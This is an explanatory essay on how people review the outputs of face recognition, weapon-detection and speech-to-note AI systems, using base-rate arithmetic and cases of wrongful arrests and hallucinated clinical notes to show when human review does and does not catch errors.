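# Human judgement in the oversight of AI systems that see, hear, select and act

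## What a person does when judging from what is seen or heard

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce risk. Police forces use AI to match faces in a crowd against lists of wanted people, hospitals to mark suspect areas on scans, call centres to turn speech into text, and armed forces to propose targets. The organisations that run these systems usually promise that a person will judge the result before anything serious follows from it. But the paper observes that those who propose oversight as a safeguard typically leave open what it should entail. How well it works depends a good deal on what the person has to judge.

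### Two photographs and a score

A police officer standing a few metres from a van with a camera on its roof might see two pictures side by side on her phone, with the number 0.64 beside them. One is a still of a man who has just walked past, and the other is a custody photograph from a watchlist, the list of people the police hope to find that day. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains in a 2026 briefing that face recognition software turns each face into a numerical template and computes a similarity score for a pair of templates. The 0.64 is a similarity score, so it does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the pictures show the same man. Some police systems disregard every score below 0.6. That cut-off is the threshold, the score above which a system raises an alert, and an alert is an output that notifies a person that the system has found what its users set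 it to look for.

The officer can tell from the two pictures alone whether they look alike, by comparing the jaw, the ears and the set of the eyes. This is a perceptual task, which means its answer comes from a signal such as an image, a sound or a radar return.

Pictures cannot always show whether the man who walked past is the man on the list, because brothers look alike and a custody photograph may be many years old. Corroboration is evidence that does not derive from the system's own output, such as a driving licence or a prison record showing that the wanted man has been in a cell since Tuesday. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, distinguishes likeness from identity. An officer who finds that the two images match has a "true alert", which becomes a "confirmed true alert" only after someone has engaged with the man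 and established who he is.

Even when an identification is certain, someone still has to decide whether to act on it. The police look for missing children as well as suspects, and a frightened fifteen-year-old needs a different approach from a man wanted for assault. An officer may also have to consider whether to make an arrest on a crowded pavement.

In practice people combine these questions. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, describes two steps. The officer compares the images and decides whether they match, then follows the usual process to decide what to do. The first step therefore covers both whether the images look alike and whether they show the same person. Combining the two is harmless when both answers are yes, but it matters a great deal when the images look alike and show different people.

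In the officer's case, perceiving is taking in how the two faces look. Judgement is concluding that something is so, or deciding what to do about it, for reasons that others can ask for and that she may have to revise, so it covers both who the man is and how to treat him. Where the difference matters, judging means concluding that he is the wanted man, and deciding means choosing whether to stop him. A sergeant can ask the officer why she thought the two men were the same person. She might answer, "The ears match, and he gave the right date of birth," but she would have to withdraw that reason if the real suspect turned up across town. Philosophers disagree about where perceiving stops and judging starts, but the officer's three questions stay distinct wherever they draw the line.

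The same questions arise with sound. Suppose an emergency call contains a word that could be "gun" or "gone". Someone has to decide which word was said, then whether the caller is reporting a weapon in the house, then whether to send armed officers. A person who correctly hears "gun" can still misunderstand the caller, who may be describing a film.

Some of these questions take longer to answer than others. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a photograph of someone at the wheel of a car. Confirming that the person is driving may take less time than judging whether the picture shows an offence. The questions also involve different kinds of uncertainty. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) separates uncertainty about what something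 looks like from uncertainty about the harm or benefit an outcome will bring. A scowl is perceptually uncertain because it may mean anger or concentration. A doctor who recommends a biopsy faces both kinds of uncertainty, since the signs of disease are ambiguous and the result of the procedure is harder to predict for some patients than for others. A sharper image would help only with the ambiguous signs.

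### The four functions of an automated system

The standard way engineers divide this work comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposed four functions that machines can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully, so a system may have highly automated analysis but leave the action entirely to people.

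At the police van, the camera acquires information by filming the street, and the software analyses it by building templates and computing scores. The officer selects an action when she decides whether to stop the man or let him go, and she carries it out by walking over to him. In the shorter formula "perceive, select, act", perceiving covers both acquisition and analysis, while selecting and acting remain separate functions.

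One step does not fit neatly into a single stage. Comparing 0.64 with 0.6 seems to be the last step of analysis, but it also selects which passers-by an officer will ever consider. Whoever set the threshold made that selection in advance for everyone who would walk past, so the analysis is complete and the selection partly made before the officer is involved.

Other systems hand over to a person at different points. Gaube and colleagues discuss a tool that highlights possible bleeding on head scans and gives its probability. The tool analyses the scan, and a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the images and chooses the treatment. The clinician can still look at the whole scan, including the parts the tool left unmarked, whereas the officer has two stills and cannot see the faces that produced no alert. An autonomous weapon system automates all four functions. Once activated, it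 selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action.

### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for a person's place in this chain are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the loop metaphor in a 1965 review of AI for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop", the position between the two, came later.

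A person in the loop has to act before the system's output can take effect. A person on the loop watches a system that proceeds by default, and can stop or change it. With people out of the loop, the system goes from signal to action without anyone approving the result or being able to intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US military's versions of these terms. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With humans out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own after activation. Some "fire and forget" missiles count as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target, even though the missile then guides itself there. The label depends on who selects the target, and the steps after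 selection may be automatic in every case.

The difference between being in the loop and on the loop is clearest when the person does nothing. If the officer leaves her phone in her pocket, nobody stops the man. If the software instead sent a patrol after him unless she cancelled within ten seconds, the patrol would go. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approval a gate and the veto a switch. The two are adjacent on the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman and colleagues used. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the scale presents this as one more increment, when it is a change in the kind of role the person has.

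These labels are clear only when the process they describe is specified. DiNapoli's example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, because they steer, but on the loop for keeping a safe distance, because they only supervise. Baum and Laux find that a driver can hold several positions in one vehicle. The driver might have to confirm each lane change, be free to overrule the choice of route, and have no chance to intervene in emergency braking because it is over too quickly. The officer at the van is in the loop for every stop, but nobody is in the loop for the thousands of comparisons that end without an alert.

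People also use "human in the loop" for different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three sources: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. Someone who labels photographs for a training set is in the loop in the last sense, but has no say over what happens to the people in them. Official language about judgement can be just as broad. US policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander could exercise that judgement hours before the weapon is used, without seeing any target.

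### Review that can change the outcome

A reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject a system's output before or after it takes effect. For example, a senior radiologist who re-reads a colleague's AI-assisted diagnosis the next morning is a reviewer. A safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy over many months is not a reviewer, because they supervise the tool and don't review individual patients' results. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the output.

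Review is meaningful when the person can detect a wrong output and has the means and authority to change what happens. Nominal review is recorded as having taken place but could not have changed the outcome, or in practice never does. Terms such as "human in the loop" do not distinguish the two. By Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose signature is required is in the loop however routine signing has become, and DiNapoli complains that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's part.

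Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when action is necessary and enough control to take it. An overseer can have one without the other. If the officer's phone showed her a name and a score but no pictures, she could call off the stop but would have no grounds for doing so. If she had both pictures and saw that the men were different, but two colleagues were already holding the man and she had no radio, she would have grounds to call off the stop but no way to do it. In both cases the log would record that an officer reviewed the alert. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

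Review can also be ineffective when the reviewer has everything she needs. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer against other evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. According to the EDPS, if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS also sets a more demanding standard, defining meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. It seems better to separate the ability to catch errors from the effect on decisions, since a reviewer may be fully able to catch errors and still make decisions worse by rejecting too many correct outputs. Legislators and courts have their own tests of when review counts.

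### Counting right and wrong answers

To tell whether review makes things better or worse, one has to count two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology on which Lynn and colleagues draw, sorts every answer by what the observer said and what was true. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, a study of forensic science trainees and novices, scores each "match" or "non-match" answer in this way, as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. The table applies these terms to an invented day at the van, when 10,000 people walk past the camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist.

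| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | 10 false alarms |
| No alert | 1 miss | 9,980 correct rejections |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the system flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of the other cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 9,980 out of 9,990, or 99.9 per cent.

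Both accuracy figures sound excellent, and yet only 9 of the 19 alerts are correct. The reason is the base rate. A tiny error rate applied to 9,990 people yields about as many alerts as a high success rate applied to 10. In general:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 100 of the 10,000 people were listed, the same software would produce 90 hits and about 10 false alarms, so nine alerts in ten would be correct. If 10 people in a crowd of 100,000 were listed, it would produce 9 hits and about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alert in twelve would be correct. The officer would see similar pairs of pictures on all three days.

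Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a higher setting cut the false alarms on the original day from 10 to 2, but also cut the hits from 9 to 7. Officers would approach fewer strangers by mistake, but three listed people would pass undetected instead of one. Measurement cannot determine which setting is right, because that depends on how bad each error is. Under the government guide, the police must choose the balance based on the circumstances and their duty to treat people fairly.

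If the officer looks at all 19 alerts at the original setting, correctly rejects 8 of the 10 false alarms and wrongly rejects 1 of the 9 hits, the police stop 8 listed people and 2 strangers. Specificity for the whole process rises, and sensitivity drops from 90 to 80 per cent. She could not have raised sensitivity above 90 per cent, because the listed person whom the software missed never appeared on her phone. Review that begins with an alert can remove false alarms and can add misses, but recovering a miss requires someone to look at cases the system passed over.

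The College of Policing describes accuracy as the combined result of the technology and the human decision, but neither of its two measures would reflect how well the officer judged an alert. The true recognition rate counts the software's correct alerts, and the false alert rate counts people wrongly flagged, whether an officer dismissed the alert at a glance or found the mistake only after stopping someone.

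Human review raises two questions. The first is when a person's review improves outcomes. This can be answered by comparing outcomes with and without the reviewer, though the answer may change as the software improves or the officer's shift grows longer. The second is whether judging involves something no machine can do, which counting errors cannot settle alone. A reviewer who never improved on the software's accuracy might still be the only one in the chain who could owe the stopped man a reason. Even if a reviewer caught every false alarm, better software might be able to do the same work next year.

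## From camera image to alert to arrest: face recognition step by step

Police use face recognition in two ways. A live system, like the one in the van, compares passers-by with a watchlist. A retrospective search, run after a crime, compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces to find a name. Both convert the image into a template, score its similarity to stored templates, and return one or more candidates. Each step discards information before a person sees the result.

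### What each step discards

Distance can reduce a face to a few pixels in a camera image, and blur, a turned head or a scarf can hide more of it. Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* describes tests at Johns Hopkins University in which a new method recognised more faces in poor footage, but faces smaller than roughly 8 by 8 pixels could still hold too little shape or texture for a reliable match. Software that rates image quality is only a partial remedy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set a group of accurate algorithms to miss 1 per cent of true pairs, then removed the 1 per cent of images that each quality tool rated worst. A perfect tool would have eliminated the misses, but some remained. In another comparison, some misses remained even after the institute removed the worst-rated 20 per cent. A system can therefore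 miss a wanted man because of a poor image without the image being flagged as poor.

The template keeps only measurements of the face. It leaves out height, build, walk and any tattoo on the neck, as well as where and when the camera recorded the person. Comparing two templates produces a single score. Two pictures of the same man in bad light might get the same score as pictures of two brothers, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Different systems also use different scales. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the forces in London and South Wales set their threshold at 0.64, while Essex Police, with another supplier's software, set it at 55.

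A face that scores below the threshold triggers no alert. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the public page about a trial the force held in 2026, says that the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who triggers no alert. This protects the privacy of people the police have no interest in, but it also means that nobody can later count the wanted people the system missed.

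The officer sees a pair of faces that the software has already rated as similar. Because the software filters out obvious mismatches, the false alarms she has to catch are the convincing ones, which makes the already difficult task of matching strangers' faces from photographs harder. Officers in Western Australia also consider the score and conditions such as lighting, and their force tells them that an alert is not in itself grounds for arrest. If the match still seems plausible, they speak to the person. That conversation provides the first new information since the camera took its picture, such as a name, a date of birth or a driving licence.

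### Searching for a name

Police can settle a live alert by talking to the person, because they already know whom they want and why, and only need to find out whether they have the right person. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that a retrospective search leaves open whether the suggested person had anything to do with the crime. Asking for identification doesn't answer that. A woman whose name came out of a database can confirm who she is, but the detective still won't know whether she was at the scene.

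If the offender's photograph is not in the database, the search can still return a ranked list, with the innocent person who looks most like the offender at the top. The larger the database, the closer that lookalike is likely to be. Requiring a minimum similarity score can leave the list empty, but only if the minimum is high enough to exclude the closest lookalike among millions.

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports that it returned the true match in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that, in practice, 81 of 4,006 searches of two databases led to a positive match, or about 2 per cent. The figures are compatible because the 99 per cent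 covers only searches for people who are in the database. In other searches, every candidate the software returns is wrong, and the operator has to reject them all.

The tests also showed that the software was more likely to return wrong candidates from some demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the threshold in November 2024, which reduced both false and correct matches, but lowered it again the same month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm. It defends the old one on the grounds that a trained operator and then an investigator look at every candidate, and that police must corroborate a match before they act.

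Investigators sometimes acted on a match without corroborating it, according to a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Roughly a third of officers wrongly believed that a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had led to any wrongful arrest. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them properly. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits, but less experienced ones, who are more likely to ask for a search, often did not, according to passages from the report quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

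### What a 0.00065 per cent error rate measures

Western Australia trialled live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that in the first three months the cameras scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong, an error rate of about 0.0009 per cent. By the end of the trial, the totals were 1,380,882 faces and 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong, and Western Australia Police Force put the error rate at 0.00065 per cent.

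Both percentages divide the wrong alerts by all the faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts instead gives 3.8 per cent at three months and 3.1 per cent at the end, which is more than four thousand times as large. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is the chance that a shopper walking past the van would trigger a false alert, about one in 150,000. But an officer deciding how to approach someone needs to know how likely it is that the alert is false, which was about one in 32.

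The base rate links the two figures. When listed people are very rare, the earlier formula for the share of correct alerts amounts to this:

correct alerts ÷ wrong alerts ≈ (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (1 − specificity)

If half as many wanted people are in the crowd, each wrong alert has half as many correct ones beside it.

The trial produced nine false alarms in 1.38 million faces, or about 6.5 per million, which is a specificity of 99.99935 per cent. Sensitivity is unknown because nobody could count the misses. If it was 90 per cent, the 283 correct alerts imply that about one passing face in 4,400 belonged to a listed person. In the table, sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while listed people become rarer.

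| Listed people among passing faces | Correct alerts per million faces | Wrong alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,400 (roughly the trial) | 205 | 6.5 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 6.5 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 12% |

The lower rows describe a long watchlist when few of the people on it pass the camera. A shorter list would also reduce false alarms, because each passer-by could be mistaken for fewer people. The Perth Royal Show may have been similar to the lower rows. Cameras there scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts, or one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. At the trial's average rate of false alarms per face scanned, one or two of those 15 alerts would be wrong, which is about one in ten instead of one in 32.

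Base rates also matter when officials set targets. A 2025 trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead had a target false alert rate of 0.1 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts, while officers intervened twice. If the rate is a share of faces scanned, the system could have raised seven false alerts and still met its target. The same rate in Western Australia would have produced nearly 1,400 false alerts alongside the 283 correct ones.

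Police Commissioner Col Blanch said officers spoke to all nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none of them, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which cites a report in The Guardian. So comparing the photographs did not spare any of the nine an encounter with the police, though speaking to them did prevent their arrest. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants the police to judge the system by how many of the trial's 122 arrests end in conviction. That would be worth knowing, but it would measure more than recognition, since a court can acquit a man whom the camera correctly identified.

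A low error rate in live use does not carry over to searches of large databases. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the watchlist at around 4,000 people. Checking 1.38 million faces against 4,000 others takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so the nine errors amount to one per roughly 600 million comparisons. Police in Florida search FACESNXT, a system that holds about 40 million mugshots and driving-licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Even at Western Australia's error rate, about one search in 15 of a database that size would turn up an innocent lookalike. Grainy stills and a looser match threshold would make these false matches more frequent.

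### Lipps, Dillon and Richardson

In April and May 2025 a woman with fake identity cards took money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service, and got back a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Officers arrested her that July while she was babysitting. She spent nearly six months in custody, until her lawyer produced bank records indicating she was in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned earlier, unrelated probation violations.

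One human check in this case seems to have worked. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that, according to the lawsuit, West Fargo police saw the same result and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. That decision did not bind Fargo police, and one of their detectives, Lucas Heck, sought a warrant. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said that his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank, when it had searched only the card. A fake card need not show the person using it, so even a perfect search could only have identified the face on the card. To link that face to the thefts, someone had to compare Lipps with the bank footage. Her lawsuit alleges that the two women differed in face and build, and that Lipps has a neck tattoo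 that the woman in the footage lacked.

Fargo denies breaking the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city says in its answer that investigators also used other methods, and it denies that Heck presented the result as a positive identification. But the city acknowledges that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it. The court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

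Robert Dillon became a suspect in an attempt to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, because the local sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition and his photograph came up. He told officers that he had been more than 300 miles away. Detectives can check an alibi through an employer or a phone company, and that evidence does not depend on what anyone looks like. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the match as the key evidence police used against his alibi. Biometric Update dates his arrest to August 2024 and CBS News to 2023; he sued in June 2026.

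Detectives in Jalil Richardson's case did check the face recognition match with a photo line-up. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and then learned that it was stolen. Face recognition software rated Richardson an 85 per cent match for the seller. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards recorded him at work during the sale. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the line-up, which detectives showed to the buyer and his brother, is the only other known investigative step. Richardson spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

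In another Jacksonville case, police arrested the wrong man even though the software had matched the face correctly. A sex offender had sent an undercover officer two pictures copied from a supermarket manager's Facebook page. The search led police to the manager, and they arrested him. A more accurate algorithm or a more careful comparison of the faces would not have prevented this, because police wrongly assumed that the man in the pictures had sent them.

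The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police have arrested since 2019 based on a false match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16. Both counts include only cases that have come to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police ran.

The police reply that the software did not make these arrests. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls it one tool among many and rejects the assumption that it was the deciding factor against Richardson. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that if an officer brought him a hit alone as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, he would probably throw the officer out of his office. Pinellas County, which runs the Florida database, says that results are never "matches" and describes failures to investigate as "a people problem". Fraser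 Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner and now a director of Facewatch, which sells the technology, agrees in *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* that the error is invariably human. They are right that in every case a person chose to make the arrest. But police forces offer human review as the safeguard against false matches, so human error in these cases is also a failure of that safeguard.

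### Why a line-up adds so little

Richardson's line-up does not corroborate the software's match, even though the two people who picked out a face used no software. The ACLU gives the reason in its lawsuit for Dillon. An innocent person returned by a search resembles the offender, because the software searches for resemblance. Detectives then fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like their suspect. None of those people came out of a search for the offender's face, so the suspect is likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, and a witness might pick him precisely because they remember the offender well.

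To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose witnesses pick the real offender 70 per cent of the time, and an innocent suspect who looks no more like the offender than the others in the line-up 10 per cent of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by seven. Now suppose a face recognition search found the suspect as the closest match among 40 million faces, and witnesses pick an innocent lookalike found this way 60 per cent of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by less than 1.2. A second witness adds just as little, because both are responding to the same resemblance.

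This argument would not apply if detectives had found Richardson through a fingerprint on the car, because the line-up would then have kept its usual value. A line-up can also clear a lookalike, since a buyer who stood next to the seller may have noticed something the camera missed. But a line-up that is informative mainly when the witness says no cannot give the police the confirmation they needed.

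The operator's comparison has the same weakness. By comparing the search picture with the candidate's photograph, she may catch a mistake, but if she agrees with the software, she has confirmed only that the faces look alike. Detroit's 2024 court settlement over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams addresses this. According to Eurasia Review, detectives there may not base a line-up on a software lead alone, or seek a warrant based only on a lead and the line-up that came from it. They need independent evidence and a supervisor's review.

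The same article proposes a test that any police force could use, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what still connects the person to the crime. In Jacksonville, no one would have shown a witness Richardson's photograph without the search, so the line-up must be removed too. In Fargo, the result depends on what other evidence Heck had, which the two sides dispute. An arrest under an existing warrant after a live alert usually passes the test, because the warrant predates the alert and the man's documents can establish who he is.

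### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a lift home with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software called Omnilert, which scans the school system's cameras for guns, had raised an alert about him when he was holding a packet of crisps. A human check had correctly found that he had no gun before anyone called the police.

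Omnilert's staff and then the school system's safety office checked the image, and they disagreed. Omnilert told CBS News Baltimore (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that its staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, gives the times. The alert went out at 7.04 pm. Two senior school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed it and cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

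The principal did not know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that zooming in this way on a phone could lead someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after learning that police had cleared the grounds. According to the inspector general, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something protruding slightly beyond the fingers, rather than to the packet itself.

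Four students sued in November 2026. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their allegations that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns. Omnilert responds that "a canceled alert must stay canceled," and that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

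The safety officials could tell that the alert was wrong, and they had the authority to reject it. Under the official procedure, police would come only if these officials validated an alert. But the system had also sent the alert "for awareness" to 15 other people, ten of them in the police department. Any of them could still phone someone about it after it was cancelled in Omnilert. Three people had rejected the doubtful image, but by the time the report reached the officers who drove to the school, it described a person with a weapon.

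The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. With so few real threats, nearly all the reviewers' work is cancelling alerts, and the outcome depends on whether the cancellations reach everyone who saw the alert. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. The app might have prevented the principal's mistake. With fewer recipients, fewer people could call the police about an alert that the safety office had already cancelled.

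## Speech and sound: reviewing a transcript instead of listening

The safety officials who cancelled the alert at Kenwood High School could look at the image that had triggered it. A doctor or police officer who approves a document drafted from speech usually checks the text against their memory of the conversation, even where a recording exists.

### From recording to document

An AI scribe records a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *For the record*, a review of the evidence from dentistry and medicine. Speech recognition software converts the recording into a transcript and labels the speakers. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into a note, which the doctor edits and approves. Some products keep the recording afterwards and others delete it.

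Researchers usually measure the transcript's accuracy by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in a correct transcript

Professional human transcribers have a word error rate of about 6 per cent. In a test of ten systems on dictated orthodontic records, the best commercial product had a rate of 5.4 per cent. But the measure gives every word the same weight. One system in that test changed the time a patient should wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Wrongly adding the word "no" to a 500-word note raises the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, even if the note now rules out a blocked bile duct that the doctor had found. Error rates also tend to be higher for non-native English speakers, and for Black patients than for white patients, so some patients' notes need closer checking.

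Condensing the transcript adds a different kind of error, because the model has to leave out most of the conversation. O'Kane and colleagues report that about 1.5 per cent of the sentences in AI-drafted notes were hallucinations, meaning they had no basis in the conversation, and that the notes wrongly omitted about 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. Assessors judged 44 per cent of the hallucinations and 17 per cent of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

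Even a perfect transcript leaves out much of what a listener notices. If a doctor asks a man whether he is taking his tablets, and he pauses, glances at his wife and says "yes", the transcript will record only the "yes". Speech software also often misrecognises or drops small sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that "yeah" in a police interview may mean only that the suspect is listening, but could look like agreement or a confession in a report.

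Audio does not record gestures or visible distress, as Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears*. Adding video can recover some of this information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that analysed video as well as audio in simulated interviews where patients went through their medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions, but a medicine's name and dose are easier to capture than a wince.

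### Checking a note from memory

The doctor who held the appointment can check the note against what they saw and heard, but only if they remember it. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a trial in which a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast gave AI scribes to 100 clinicians for 16 weeks. One doctor described finding an unexpected passage in a note and not knowing whether the conversation had happened: "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation". The same doctor said that checking a note could take as long as writing it.

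Of the 43 clinicians who answered the trial's survey, 47 per cent had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. Such errors are hard to catch from memory because they are plausible for almost any patient, and a doctor who sees twenty people in a day may not remember which of them smoked.

The largest set of notes comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, when 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked the doctors to look for errors in a sample of their own drafts. The doctors rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the appointment. They found omissions in 18 per cent, hallucinations in 11.5 per cent, and real remarks that the software had wrongly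 included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. In 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the treatment plan.

If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious. The true figure could be higher, because the doctors were judging their own appointments and could report only what they noticed. But the doctors also knew they were looking for errors, and probably read these drafts more carefully than usual.

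Doctors left 143 of the 960 notes with available data, about 15 per cent, exactly as the software had drafted them. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since the doctors found nothing wrong with two-thirds of the drafts they rated. It is harder to explain why one doctor changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent, when quality ratings were similar across specialties. Writing style may explain some of that gap, but it is too wide for the amount of editing to reliably indicate how many errors a draft contained.

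Formal audits can also rely on a transcript instead of the recording. Before the Gold Coast trial, a senior clinician used the AI scribe's own transcript to compare 18 AI-drafted notes with doctors' notes of the same appointments. The clinician could use the transcript to find things a note had added or left out, but not words the scribe had misheard, because those would appear in both the transcript and the AI draft. The AI drafts scored 37.1 out of 40 on average and the doctors' notes 34.6. Doctors who write notes from memory also leave things out, and the AI drafts were more thorough than the doctors' notes, though slightly less accurate.

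### Why missing words are harder to catch

Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that AI software in Heber City, Utah, drafted a police report stating that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The officer noticed the error before submitting the report, as anyone would have. If the software had instead left out a witness's mention of a second man, the report would still have read smoothly, and the error would have been harder to notice.

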